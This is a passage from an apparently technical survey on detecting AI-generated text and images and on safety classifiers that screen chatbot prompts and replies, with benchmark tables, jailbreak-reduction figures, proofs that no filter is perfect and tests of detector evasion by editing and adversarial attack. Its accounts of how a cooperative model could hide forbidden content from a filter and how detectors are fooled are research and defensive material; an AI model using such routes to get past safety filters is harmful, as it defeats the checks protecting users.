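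Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved. The formula doesn't give its current size, but detector tests provide an estimate. Pangram caught at least 98% of each model's restaurant reviews at an FPR of 0.75%, so TV for those reviews was probably about 0.97 or more. Ordinary output from the models in that test was evidently far from the limit. A detector's failure doesn't show that TV is small, since Pangram missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but a classifier trained on them caught 97.4%. The limit could become more important if companies trained models to match human writing, or if users routinely had them imitate particular authors.

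### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit on detecting a single text is much less severe for a collection. If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is above zero for one text, it approaches 1 as the number of independent texts from the same source grows. The number required grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the single-text distance, so a distance half as large requires about four times as many texts.

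In the example with three answers, the detector flags 50% of human texts and 60% of the model's, so it is useless for judging a single post. Suppose an account has published 500 posts. A human account would average 250 flags and an account run by the model would average 300, each with a standard deviation of about 11. A rule that reports accounts with at least 285 flags would wrongly report about 0.1% of human accounts and catch about 92% of the model's. No detector with the same false positive rate could catch more than 10.1% of the model's posts if it judged each post separately.

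This suits influence campaigns and review fraud, where one account often posts many texts. A seller's 300 reviews of 40 words each may be too short to judge separately, but together they contain 12,000 words. A platform can also estimate what share of an account's posts are generated:

share = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 30% of the posts, the estimated share of machine-written posts is (0.30 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 33%, but this doesn't show which posts are machine-written.

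The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent, and for a single author they often aren't. Someone with an unusually formal style may be wrongly flagged repeatedly, and 500 copies of one advertisement are no better evidence than a single copy. An account's own writing from before ChatGPT is a useful baseline. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, relays a test of the *Pan African Review*, a publication whose careful English, according to one contributor, triggers detectors. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles from before 2024, but the share it flagged rose in 2024 and then climbed steeply in 2025 and 2026. A bias against the magazine's style would have shown up in the older articles too, unless Pangram had been trained on them.

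A campaign can avoid this kind of test by spreading its posts over thousands of accounts. Investigators then need other evidence, such as shared links or posting times, to work out which accounts belong together before combining the scores.

Correctly identifying a text as machine-written doesn't show that it is harmful, and Emi and Spero warn that AI detection can't establish whether a text is true. To act against an account for fraud or manipulation, a platform needs evidence of the deception itself, such as reviews of products the reviewer never bought.

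## Flagging harmful content in a model's text

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, labels text as harmful or harmless under a written policy. Companies run one on their chatbots' replies and usually another on users' prompts. To build a classifier, a team writes the policy, decides what the classifier will read and labels examples. The team then trains a model on the examples, or gives an existing model the policy as instructions, and tests how often the classifier flags harmless text. It also has to choose whether to check replies once they are finished or while the chatbot is still writing them.

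### Writing the policy

A policy divides harm into categories and describes what each one forbids. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 categories, including fraud, privacy violations, self-harm, hate speech and chemical weapons. Its category for illegal activities covers "actionable assistance or encouragement" for crimes such as theft and property destruction. It permits a history of bank robbery but not a plan for robbing a particular bank. The weapons categories forbid only content that "materially enables" harm, so annotators still have to decide how much detail to allow.

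Other companies define harmful text differently. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) counts a rude reply as safe if it gives no practical help with causing harm. A reply whose only objectionable content is an ethnic slur would therefore break the Iris policy but not the HaloGuard one.

Iris scores every text separately for each category and flags the text if any score reaches 0.5. A team can change the threshold for a single category, for instance to be stricter about chemical weapons than about adult content.

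### What the classifier reads

A classifier given only a chatbot's reply can't distinguish harmless replies from harmful ones when the difference depends on the user's question. For example, "Yes, do it tonight. She deserves it" is harmless if the user asked whether to throw a surprise party for a sister, but it encourages property destruction if the user asked whether to set fire to the sister's car.

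Reading only the prompt doesn't work either. The question about the car looks just as harmful when the chatbot answers that arson is a crime and could hurt someone. A guard that checks replies therefore needs the prompt as context but should judge only the reply.

A guard that receives both the prompt and the reply can still base its label on the prompt alone. In the first training set that Lenin and colleagues used, 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first word, so the prompt was usually enough to predict the label. They tested the guard on 332 pairs of replies, each pair containing a harmless and a harmful reply to the same prompt. It flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless reply, which would have happened in some pairs if it had been classifying the replies badly, so it was evidently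 classifying the prompts.

### Labelling the examples

Harmful replies are hard to label consistently. Ovalle and colleagues had a panel of language models label about 60,000 of their training examples, then compared a sample of those labels with the majority view of three human annotators. The labels matched the majority view on 88% of requests and 83% of replies.

The choice of training examples matters as much as their labels. When Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding matching harmful ones, the false positive rate halved, but the true positive rate fell by 17 percentage points because the guard model had begun to classify whole topics as safe.

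### Guards with a built-in policy

The first widely used classifiers scored toxicity. Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit released in 2017, estimates how likely a comment is to seem rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. That definition suits a newspaper's comment section, but it doesn't cover a polite explanation of how to commit fraud, and it may cover a victim's account of abuse that repeats the insults.

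In 2023, Meta turned a language model into a safety classifier called Llama Guard. The model reads a conversation and a list of harm categories, and its training teaches it to write "safe" or "unsafe". A program can turn this verdict into a score by comparing the probabilities of the two words:

*s* = *P*(unsafe) / (*P*(unsafe) + *P*(safe))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 60% and "safe" 20%, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Llama Guard 4, the current version, has 12 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has versions with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on the context or the audience.

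These guard models output only a few words, so they take fairly little compute to run, and their training includes many borderline cases. But each is trained on one policy, so a company with a different policy has to retrain the guard or accept verdicts that don't quite fit.

Much smaller models can do similar work. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that has only 0.3 billion parameters and doesn't generate text. It puts the names of the possible labels in front of the text, and an encoder processes the whole sequence at once, so each label's embedding reflects the text and each word's embedding reflects the labels. A small network then turns each label's embedding into a score. On short texts, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for the largest Qwen3Guard.

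GLiGuard scores safety, refusal and 14 harm categories together, and fixed rules combine the results. One rule flags a reply if any harm category applies, even if the general safety score alone would not flag it. This raised F1, a combined measure of precision and detection rate, from 88.9 to 91.0 on one set of replies but lowered it slightly on three others. Another rule marks a reply as safe if GLiGuard detects a refusal. This rule is usually right, but it could pass a reply that opens with an apology and then gives the forbidden instructions.

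### Guards that read the policy each time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, reads a policy in its instructions and reasons about the text before giving a verdict. A company can change the policy by editing a document, which is useful if its rules change often or if it has few labelled examples of a new kind of harm. The written reasoning can help a reviewer understand the verdict, although it may not reflect what determined the verdict.

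The reasoning takes a lot of compute. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard generated an average of 1,758 tokens per item at its highest effort setting.

Long reasoning also makes the threshold hard to adjust. It usually determines the verdict before the model gives it, so the model's scores cluster near 0 and 1. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 10.1% of harmless replies by default. When Ovalle and colleagues raised the threshold until it flagged at most 5% of harmless replies, it caught only 35.4% of harmful ones. Shieldstral, a guard from Mistral that also reads the policy but gives its verdict in one token, caught 65.7% at the same limit. The problem therefore seems to come from the long reasoning rather than from supplying the policy at run time.

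### Training data from written rules

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, published in 2025, are trained on data generated from a written policy, called a constitution, that describes forbidden and permitted content. Language models write many examples of each, and Anthropic uses them to train one classifier for prompts and another for replies. This provides examples of harms that are rare in real conversations, and the company can generate new ones when the rules change.

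In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) summarise Anthropic's results with classifiers. The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation required. A later version runs a lightweight check on all traffic and sends only what it flags to a stronger classifier. Anthropic estimates its computing overhead at about 1%, and in a month of use it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

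Anthropic has not released its classifiers, but *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the method to an open model that screens prompts. Its constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose, so that alarming words alone wouldn't be enough to identify a harmful prompt.

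HaloGuard 2.0 extends this to replies. To stop the guard from judging the prompt alone, Lenin and colleagues generated 106,043 further replies, pairing each safe reply with a harmful one to the same prompt. About half of the harmful replies begin harmlessly. In an early attempt, the safe and harmful replies in each pair came from different language models. The share of test pairs the guard got right rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. This was probably partly because the guard had learned to recognise the models' writing styles, a shortcut much like the file formats that mislead image classifiers. The final version uses the same model for both replies in a pair.

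### Weighing two readings

Some prompts have both a harmless and a harmful reading. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents Arbiter, a guard that writes the strongest argument for each reading and compares the two before deciding. If someone asks how to kill a process that won't die, Arbiter first writes an argument that the user means a frozen computer program, then one for the most plausible harmful reading. It also lists the words that made it flag a prompt. Arbiter classifies only prompts, so its results don't show how well the method would work on replies.

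The gain from arguing both sides is modest. With one training set, Arbiter reached an F1 of 84.4 on prompts from another collection, compared with 82.8 for an otherwise similar guard that didn't reason and 83.3 for one that reasoned in the ordinary way. Arbiter's training gives the final label more weight than the long passages of reasoning. Without that weighting, Arbiter scored 81.6, lower than the guard that didn't reason.

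The same researchers then built LR-Guard, which replaces the two written arguments and the comparison with 32 learned tokens (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*). The model processes the tokens all at once and writes out the reasoning only on request. This made it 19.4 times as fast as Arbiter when handling one prompt at a time, with similar accuracy. The reconstructed reasoning is useful to a reviewer, but LR-Guard produces it after the decision, so it isn't a record of how the model reached it.

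All these guards work from text, whereas the detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) uses the internal activations of the model that receives the prompt. This adds almost no computation but requires access to that model.

### Whole replies or token by token

A guard that waits for the whole reply has the most evidence, but the user either waits too or reads the text before the verdict arrives. Some systems check the reply in chunks of perhaps 200 tokens. HaloGuard 2.0 gives a new score after every token. It stops the reply at the first token *t* where

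*p*ₜ ≥ 0.975, or both *p*ₜ₋₁ and *p*ₜ ≥ 0.70

Here *p*ₜ is the estimated probability that the reply so far is harmful. Scores of 0.10, 0.35, 0.72 and 0.81 would stop the reply at the fourth token, while 0.10, 0.72, 0.40 and 0.20 would let it continue. The higher limit lets the guard catch very short harmful replies. The lower one requires two high scores in a row, so a single ambiguous word doesn't end a harmless answer.

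Training the guard requires marking where the harmful content starts in each harmful reply. Tokens before that point are labeled safe and all later ones harmful, and mistakes near the boundary count more. This trains the guard to decide both whether and when to act.

Timing and overall accuracy can conflict. Lenin and colleagues built their final guard by averaging the weights of two versions, one trained on the original data and one trained further on the matched pairs. In an earlier round, the averaged guard had an F1 of 81.0 but caught only 47.6% of replies that turned harmful partway through. The second version alone caught 72.6%, but its F1 was 76.3. Even a good token-by-token guard lets some harmful text through before flagging it, unless the company delays showing the most recent few words.

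### Accuracy on replies

Most papers report F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

Papers usually report F1 multiplied by 100. Four collections of labelled replies appear in most comparisons. HarmBench contains replies to requests for harmful behaviour. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF contain questions and answers with human safety labels. XSTest contains many safe replies to prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as questions about killing a computer process. Lenin and colleagues give the error rates behind HaloGuard 2.0's F1 on all four.

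| Benchmark | Replies | Share harmful | F1 | Harmless replies flagged (FPR) | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 50.0% | 96.4 | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 57.4% | 83.0 | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 5,978 | 55.2% | 81.7 | 17.7% | 21.1% |
| XSTest | 446 | 17.5% | 85.4 | 5.4% | 6.4% |

These results are somewhat optimistic because Lenin and colleagues designed the training pairs, though new, partly around the guard's earlier mistakes on the same benchmarks.

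Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who work for a chip company that sells its own guard, tested three other guards on the same replies. The next table shows their results, along with the developers' own figures for GLiGuard and HaloGuard 2.0. The last row shows the score a program would get by flagging every reply, based on the shares of harmful replies in the table above.

| F1 on replies | HarmBench | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | XSTest |
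|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 82.4 | 69.8 | 43.7 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion) | 86.7 | 86.5 | 69.6 | 93.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (21 billion) | 86.4 | 83.2 | 64.9 | 90.6 |
| GLiGuard (0.3 billion) | 91.0 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 74.3 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (0.8 billion) | 96.4 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 85.4 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 72.9 | 71.1 | 29.8 |

A program that flags every reply gets a higher F1 score than Llama Guard 4 on BeaverTails, but this result reflects how F1 works more than how good the guard is. A guard that caught 54% of the harmful replies and never flagged a harmless one would also score about 69.8, and it would be far more useful than a program that flags everything. When most test items are harmful, missed harm lowers F1 much more than false alarms do.

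XSTest rewards the opposite behaviour, and GLiGuard's score there suggests that it reacts to alarming words, which its developers list as a problem to fix. Zaratiana and colleagues describe GLiGuard's figures as F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, while the other guards' figures appear to cover only the harmful class, so comparisons need care. The SafeRLHF samples may also differ between papers, so the small guards' lead on that benchmark is uncertain.

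Ovalle and colleagues compared guards on their own set of 1,040 harmful and 3,298 harmless replies. The last column shows how many harmful replies each guard caught with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of the harmless ones.

| Guard | F1 | FPR by default | Caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 89.0 | 5.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), "controversial" counted as harmful | 73.9 | 6.4% | 66.3% |
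| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), "controversial" counted as harmless | 64.1 | 1.7% | 64.9% |
| Shieldstral (3 billion) | 71.0 | 4.5% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (21 billion) | 67.9 | 10.1% | 35.4% |

Iris has an advantage on this test because its training followed the same policy. On six public sets of replies with their original labels, Iris averaged 82.0 and Shieldstral 85.3.

Results in English may not hold in other languages. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 missed 4.6% of harmful replies in English and 22.2% in Hindi.

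### Accuracy on prompts

Guards usually score higher on prompts than on replies, so the two kinds of result shouldn't be mixed. In tests by Manohararajah and Thangarasa, Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard each averaged 5 to 8 points higher on English prompts. Some prompt tests are also very easy. HarmBench's prompts are all harmful, so a program can get a perfect F1 by flagging everything, and the set can't be used to measure false alarms.

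Other sets contain only harmless prompts that sound harmful. The table shows how many prompts each guard flagged in two of these sets, PHTest and the hardest thousand prompts of OR-Bench.

| Guard | Average F1 on English prompts | PHTest flagged | OR-Bench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.8 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion) | 89.9 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 86.3 | 17.8% | 90.5% |
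| Polyglot-DC2-Guard, the testers' own | 88.9 | 9.8% | 7.2% |

Qwen3Guard has the best F1 but flags four in five of the OR-Bench prompts. Ordinary users rarely send prompts like these, so flag rates would be much lower in normal traffic. But nurses, security engineers and crime novelists send them often, and a guard like this could make a chatbot nearly useless for them.

A guard on normal traffic needs a far lower false positive rate than most benchmarks measure. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set a guard's threshold on ordinary conversations and tested it on 24 sets of harmful prompts. The guard caught an average of 44% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 5% at a rate of 0.1%. If a service received a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, the guard would flag 440 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones at the 1% rate, a precision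 of 4.2%. At the 0.1% rate, it would flag 50 harmful prompts and 999 harmless ones, a precision of 4.8%. The stricter threshold barely improves precision here because it removes almost as large a share of the correct flags as of the wrong ones.

Further training improved the guard's detection but also caused more false alarms. At the 1% setting, one retrained version caught 55% of the harmful text, but the share of XSTest's harmless prompts it flagged rose from 0.4% to 9.4%.

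### Disputed labels and "controversial" items

A guard can lose points on a benchmark for correctly following its own policy, because the benchmark's labels are based on a different policy. Ovalle and colleagues asked two language models to check public benchmarks against the Iris policy and removed every item whose label both models rejected. This removed about 16% of both prompts and replies. XSTest lost only 2.5% of its replies, but BeaverTails lost 22.3%, including more than a third of the replies it labels harmful.

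The F1 of gpt-oss-safeguard on BeaverTails rose from 72.2 to 91.4 after the removal of replies on which two capable models disagreed with the human label. The higher score probably exaggerates how good the guard is, because other models are likely to disagree with the label on the same replies. Still, the 19-point gap is larger than most differences between competing guards.

Lenin and colleagues checked 3,107 errors that one version of HaloGuard made on the benchmarks. They judged two thirds to be real mistakes by the guard, and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some errors counted in more than one category. A developer has an interest in finding fault with the labels, but these shares are broadly in line with those Ovalle and colleagues found.

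Qwen3Guard's scores depend heavily on whether its "controversial" label counts as harmful. On the Iris test, treating controversial replies as harmful instead of harmless raised its F1 from 64.1 to 73.9. Based on the figures, it caught about 71% of harmful replies when the label counted as harmful and about 50% when it counted as harmless. For prompts, counting the label as harmful raised the false positive rate from 5.9% to 29.3%.

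Yet when both readings of its reply scores may flag 5% of harmless replies, they catch nearly the same share of harmful ones, 66.3% and 64.9%. Counting controversial items as harmful therefore mostly lowers the threshold. Manohararajah and Thangarasa use whichever reading gives the better F1 on each benchmark, which a company can't do with live traffic. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark raised their own guard's average by about three points.

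### What the text doesn't show

Better labels wouldn't help when the text doesn't contain the fact that determines whether it is harmful. The clearest example is a false claim, such as a reply telling a patient that two medicines are safe to take together when the combination could kill them. The sentence would look the same if it were true. A guard may have learned enough about medicine to detect the error, but it would need to consult a reliable source for recent or obscure claims. None of the 14 Iris categories covers false statements as such.

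The text also often doesn't reveal the user's intent. A nurse and a person in crisis might ask about overdose thresholds in the same words and receive the same reply. Even if 995 of 1,000 people who ask have good reasons, the guard has to give all 1,000 replies the same verdict. Whoever writes the policy has to decide whether helping the 995 justifies the risk of answering the other five.

Much technical knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses. An explanation of a software flaw, for example, helps some readers repair it and others exploit it. Lenin and colleagues try to separate harmful text from legitimate text by how specific and usable the instructions are. This works for general explanations, but not for details that people repairing the flaw need as much as attackers do.

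Quotation or fiction can make otherwise harmful text harmless. A threat spoken by a character in a novel threatens nobody, and a newspaper may quote a real threat to report it. But a working recipe for a poison is just as dangerous in a novel. A guard can take quotation or fiction into account only if its input shows that the text is quoted or fictional. If a writer asks a chatbot to continue a scene and the guard receives only the new page, a villain's speech may look like a real threat.

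Harm can also build up over several replies. One reply might identify a person's workplace, another when their shift ends, and a third their car. Each is harmless in most conversations, but together they could help a stalker. Iris uses the earlier turns of a conversation as context, which should help when all of these replies are in the same conversation. HaloGuard 2.0 doesn't yet score whole conversations.

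### Proofs that no filter is perfect

Two theoretical papers argue that some of these limits are permanent. David Glukhov and colleagues made three arguments in *LLM Censorship* (2023).

A language model can write any program, and a policy may forbid some programs because of what they do, such as destroying a stranger's files. But Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. So no filter can enforce such a policy without ever making a mistake. The theorem does not rule out a filter that is right about nearly all the programs people actually request. A filter can also catch every harmful program by rejecting any it can't verify as safe, but it will then reject some harmless ones too.

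Their second argument assumes that a model can express forbidden content in a form that its intended reader can interpret but the filter can't. A filter that judges text by its meaning would then have no meaning to judge. The logic is hard to dispute, but the argument requires a cooperative model and a reader who knows how to interpret the output. The filter could also reject text that it can't interpret.

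The third argument is that a filter judging each piece of text separately can't stop someone from assembling permitted pieces into something the policy forbids. Preventing this would mean blocking pieces that are useful and innocent in other settings. The problem is more serious when the assembly takes little skill. It may be easy to combine a few personal details, but much harder to turn scattered facts about chemistry into a weapon.

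Sarah Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from cost. Their argument for prompts has three premises:

1. The filter has less computing power than the model it protects.
2. There are puzzles that take a certain amount of computing to solve and have no shortcut.
3. The model can solve such a puzzle and will act on what it finds.

So for some models, some harmful prompts are indistinguishable from harmless ones to any such filter. The model recovers the harmful request, but the filter would need more computation to do the same. Ball and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for some settings in which the filter checks replies.

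The first premise is realistic, since companies deliberately build filters that use little compute. The second is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. The third depends on the model, which could still refuse if it recognised the request as harmful. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't ensure safety on their own. Their proof does not rule out a filter with as much computing power as the model, or one that reads the model's internal activations.

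Both papers are about whether a perfect filter can exist. They don't estimate how often a filter fails on the prompts people send, most of which involve no puzzles or hidden meanings. These proofs are compatible with the fall from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's test, but they would also be compatible with a much better or worse result.

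## Testing detectors against editing and deliberate evasion

Content often changes before a detector receives it. Platforms compress pictures, people take screenshots of them, and editors shorten and translate texts. Some people also alter content to get it past a detector. An evaluator can measure the effects of both kinds of change by starting with a detector that works on untouched items, then making the test harder in stages.

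### Planning the test

The evaluator collects genuine and generated items of the same kind. Before altering any of them, the evaluator sets the detector's threshold, for example so that it wrongly flags 1% of the genuine items. The evaluator first makes the same ordinary changes to both groups, because people edit and share genuine items too. For images, these changes include compression, resizing, screenshots, reposting and photographing a screen or printout. For text, they include correction, shortening and translation.

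Changing an image can shift all of a detector's scores, make generated and real images harder to tell apart, or both. Suppose a detector catches 90% of untouched generated images at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. After compression, it catches 40% and wrongly flags 0.1% of real images. If lowering the threshold until the FPR is back at 1% raises the true positive rate (TPR) to 70%, the old threshold caused 30 points of the loss, and the other 20 were lost because compression made the images harder to tell apart. A platform that compresses every upload can recover those 30 points by setting its threshold on compressed images, but a newsroom that receives files with unknown histories can't easily do the same.

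The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to label altered items. A photograph of a printed photograph is still genuine. An essay that a person wrote in Polish and a model translated into English is harder to label, because the model chose the English wording but not the ideas.

Deliberate evasion comes next, with opponents who know more and more about the detector.

| Stage | What the opponent knows | What to record besides TPR, FPR and quality |
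|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes | There is no opponent | Type, strength and number of changes |
| No knowledge | Only that some detector may check the item | Which generators the opponent can choose from |
| Access to answers | The verdicts or scores for items the opponent submits | Number of queries, and whether answers include a score |
| Full knowledge | The detector's design, weights and threshold | Largest change allowed, and whether a watermark's key stays secret |

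The detector's true positive rate shouldn't rise as opponents gain knowledge, because an opponent can always ignore the extra knowledge. If the rate does rise, the evaluator has probably simulated the better-informed opponent badly.

Evasion tests need to measure the quality of the altered items, because otherwise a blank page would count as a successful evasion. Reviewers can compare the original and altered versions without knowing which is which. If 40% of altered items evade the detector and reviewers judge half of those to be as good as the originals, the effective evasion rate is 20%.

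### Reposted and re-photographed images

Li, Wang and colleagues tested ordinary changes to images on a large scale in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. Their RRDataset contains 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images of everyday life and sensitive subjects such as wars, disasters and politics. They sent each image through messaging and social media apps two to six times. Separately, they re-digitised each image by scanning or photographing a printout, or by photographing a screen or projection.

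They tested 17 detectors, 10 vision-language models (general AI models that accept pictures and text) and 192 people. All but one of the detectors had first been trained on part of RRDataset, which should have helped them. The table shows selected TPRs, with FPRs in brackets.

| | Original | Reposted | Re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5% (4.5%) | 92.8% (4.9%) | 64.3% (3.8%) |
| DIRE | 89.7% (1.8%) | 90.3% (2.1%) | 1.4% (1.1%) |
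| AIDE | 79.0% (21.1%) | 74.7% (21.3%) | 76.0% (16.9%) |
| SAFE | 98.3% (11.8%) | 0.9% (1.2%) | 2.3% (1.2%) |
| GPT-4o, a vision-language model | 96.3% (7.3%) | 79.4% (10.0%) | 69.2% (23.1%) |
| People, everyday scenes | 64.9% (18.4%) | 46.9% (28.4%) | 42.0% (16.5%) |
| People, sensitive scenes | 46.2% (15.8%) | 23.3% (20.9%) | 29.2% (34.9%) |

SAFE, which relies on fine pixel detail, was the best at detecting original fakes but almost useless after reposting. DIRE, which measures how well a diffusion model can reconstruct an image, handled reposted images but not re-digitised ones. A single robustness score would not show this difference. DRCT-ConvB had the highest overall accuracy, 89.6%, and GPT-4o came second without any training for the task. When the researchers told GPT-4o how reposting and re-digitising alter images, its accuracy on re-digitised images rose from 73.1% to 78.6%.

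People improved after seeing a few more examples. Averaged over all conditions, their TPR rose from 42.1% to 55.9% and their FPR fell from 22.5% to 18.1%. But the study had no control group that skipped the examples, and the second test seems to have reused the first one's images, so some of the gain may come from practice.

### Compression and chains of edits

*Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced AIGIBench, which includes a robustness test of 11 detectors, with results averaged over 25 sets of images. After JPEG compression at quality 50 out of 100, eight detectors caught fewer than 2% of the generated images. Two of them, SAFE and LaDeDa, had caught 63.0% and 54.9% before compression and caught none afterwards. They also stopped flagging any genuine images, so they would seem to have improved if judged only by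 their false positive rates.

Average precision, which doesn't depend on the threshold, shows which detectors could still tell generated images from real ones. Chance is about 50% on these balanced sets. SAFE fell from 82.6% to 48.7%, so no choice of threshold would have made it useful. CLIPDetection uses embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Its average precision fell only from 75.6% to 71.6% while its TPR dropped from 71.5% to 33.0%, so much of its loss came from the threshold. Halving an image's size and enlarging it again did less harm to most detectors.

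*TextRich* (2026) also found compression the most damaging of three ordinary changes when it tested the detector NPR on text-containing pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. But the generated pictures were PNG files and some of the real ones were JPEGs, so compression may have removed this difference in format as well as traces of generation. Zhou and Wang had to correct for the same problem in their audit of training-free detectors.

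Processing can also make detectors flag genuine images as generated. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) collected 1.43 million real and generated images and put their test images through random chains of edits. The edits included 35 kinds of change at five strengths, among them compression by neural networks. On the hardest processed images, the best detector as released had an AUROC of 0.550, barely above chance. The added errors were largely false alarms on genuine images. Neural compression caused these false alarms especially often, perhaps because it rebuilds a picture with a network, as many image generators do.

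Gushchin and colleagues also tested vision-language models. After every group of changes, these models flagged more fakes and more photographs as AI-generated, so their TPR rose even as they became worse at telling the two apart.

### Seven commercial detectors

Succinct Labs' *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* reports a test with an opponent who knows nothing about the detector. Succinct promotes proof of authenticity as an alternative to detection, so it has an interest in the outcome. Succinct assembled 15,630 images, many of them useful for fraud, such as receipts and pictures of damaged goods. The set contained 1,563 real images, 7,815 images generated or edited by five AI models, and 6,252 altered copies of the AI images.

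On untouched images, three of the seven commercial detectors flagged 81% to 95% of the AI images, while the other four flagged 36% to 49%. After simple edits with ordinary photo-editing functions, the detection rates of the best three fell from 98%, 90% and 90% to 36%, 11% and 13%.

Those figures seem to describe the worst case. Succinct altered only images from the two AI models that were hardest to detect, and one of the three detectors remained usable on images from one of those models. Succinct also left the real images unaltered, so it gives no FPR for processed photographs. In its favour, Succinct published its data and code and registered its main hypothesis in advance, which was that in every category of image, some alteration would lower the average scores of all seven detectors. This held in seven of the eight categories.

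Succinct then combined the detectors in three ways: by averaging their scores, taking the highest or taking the lowest. Averaging and taking the highest worked well on untouched images, but all three methods became much worse after processing. Some arithmetic shows why combining has limited value here. If the best three missed processed images independently, at least one would flag

1 − 0.64 × 0.89 × 0.87 ≈ 50%

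of them, and in practice detectors tend to miss the same images. Requiring only one flag also produces more false alarms, as it did with the 23 separate text classifiers.

Combining detectors may help more against an opponent who has prepared for one particular detector. *RAID* (2025) tested seven detectors and found that images altered to fool any one of them had a success rate of 7.5% or less against at least one other. These images mostly fooled detectors similar in design to the one targeted. Simple processing, by contrast, damages traces that many detectors rely on.

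Succinct Labs' summary, *Seeing Is Not Believing*, concludes that detecting fakes "may be the wrong approach entirely". The test supports a narrower conclusion, that a detector's success on untouched images doesn't show how it will perform when someone has a reason to alter them. Proving authenticity is also limited, because most genuine photographs have no signed record.

### Results of deliberate evasion

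Carlini and Farid lowered an image detector's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.22, far below chance, without access to the detector, according to *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026). Krishna and colleagues reported in 2023 that rewording can defeat text detectors. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues removed the watermarks of every scheme they tested with only a minor loss of quality.

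*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) found that image detectors under attack also gave wrong answers with high confidence scores. A reviewer who checks only borderline scores would therefore miss many of the evasions.

### Training on altered images

A common defence is to include altered images in the training data. Gushchin and colleagues retrained detectors on their own images with ordinary changes such as compression and blur, but held out other kinds of change for the test. The best AUROC on the hardest processed images rose from 0.550 to 0.752. The new images and the alterations both contributed, so this doesn't show how much either helped alone. After retraining, the detector RINE improved from 0.443 to 0.634 on the hardest images but fell from 0.973 to 0.882 on the older GenImage collection.

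Li, Yan and colleagues trained five detectors with rotated, recoloured or partly masked images and found little benefit. Training with rotated images reduced the share of real images that CLIPDetection wrongly flagged from 26.7% to 13.9%, but it also reduced the share of AI-generated images it caught from 71.5% to 54.9%. The experiment tested the detectors on unaltered images, so this training might still help them with altered ones.

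Adversarial training uses the most damaging alterations a program can find. In its usual form, it looks for the detector weights θ that minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(*g*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*)

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *g*_θ the detector and ℓ the penalty for a wrong classification. For each image, the program looks for the alteration δ, no larger than ε, that causes the highest penalty. It then adjusts the detector's weights θ to reduce that penalty.

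Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested this on five detectors of manipulated faces. They trained every detector on one collection and made a fifth of the training images adversarial. The table shows how many deliberately altered images the detectors misclassified. The last column gives the training strategy that did best on the collection used for training.

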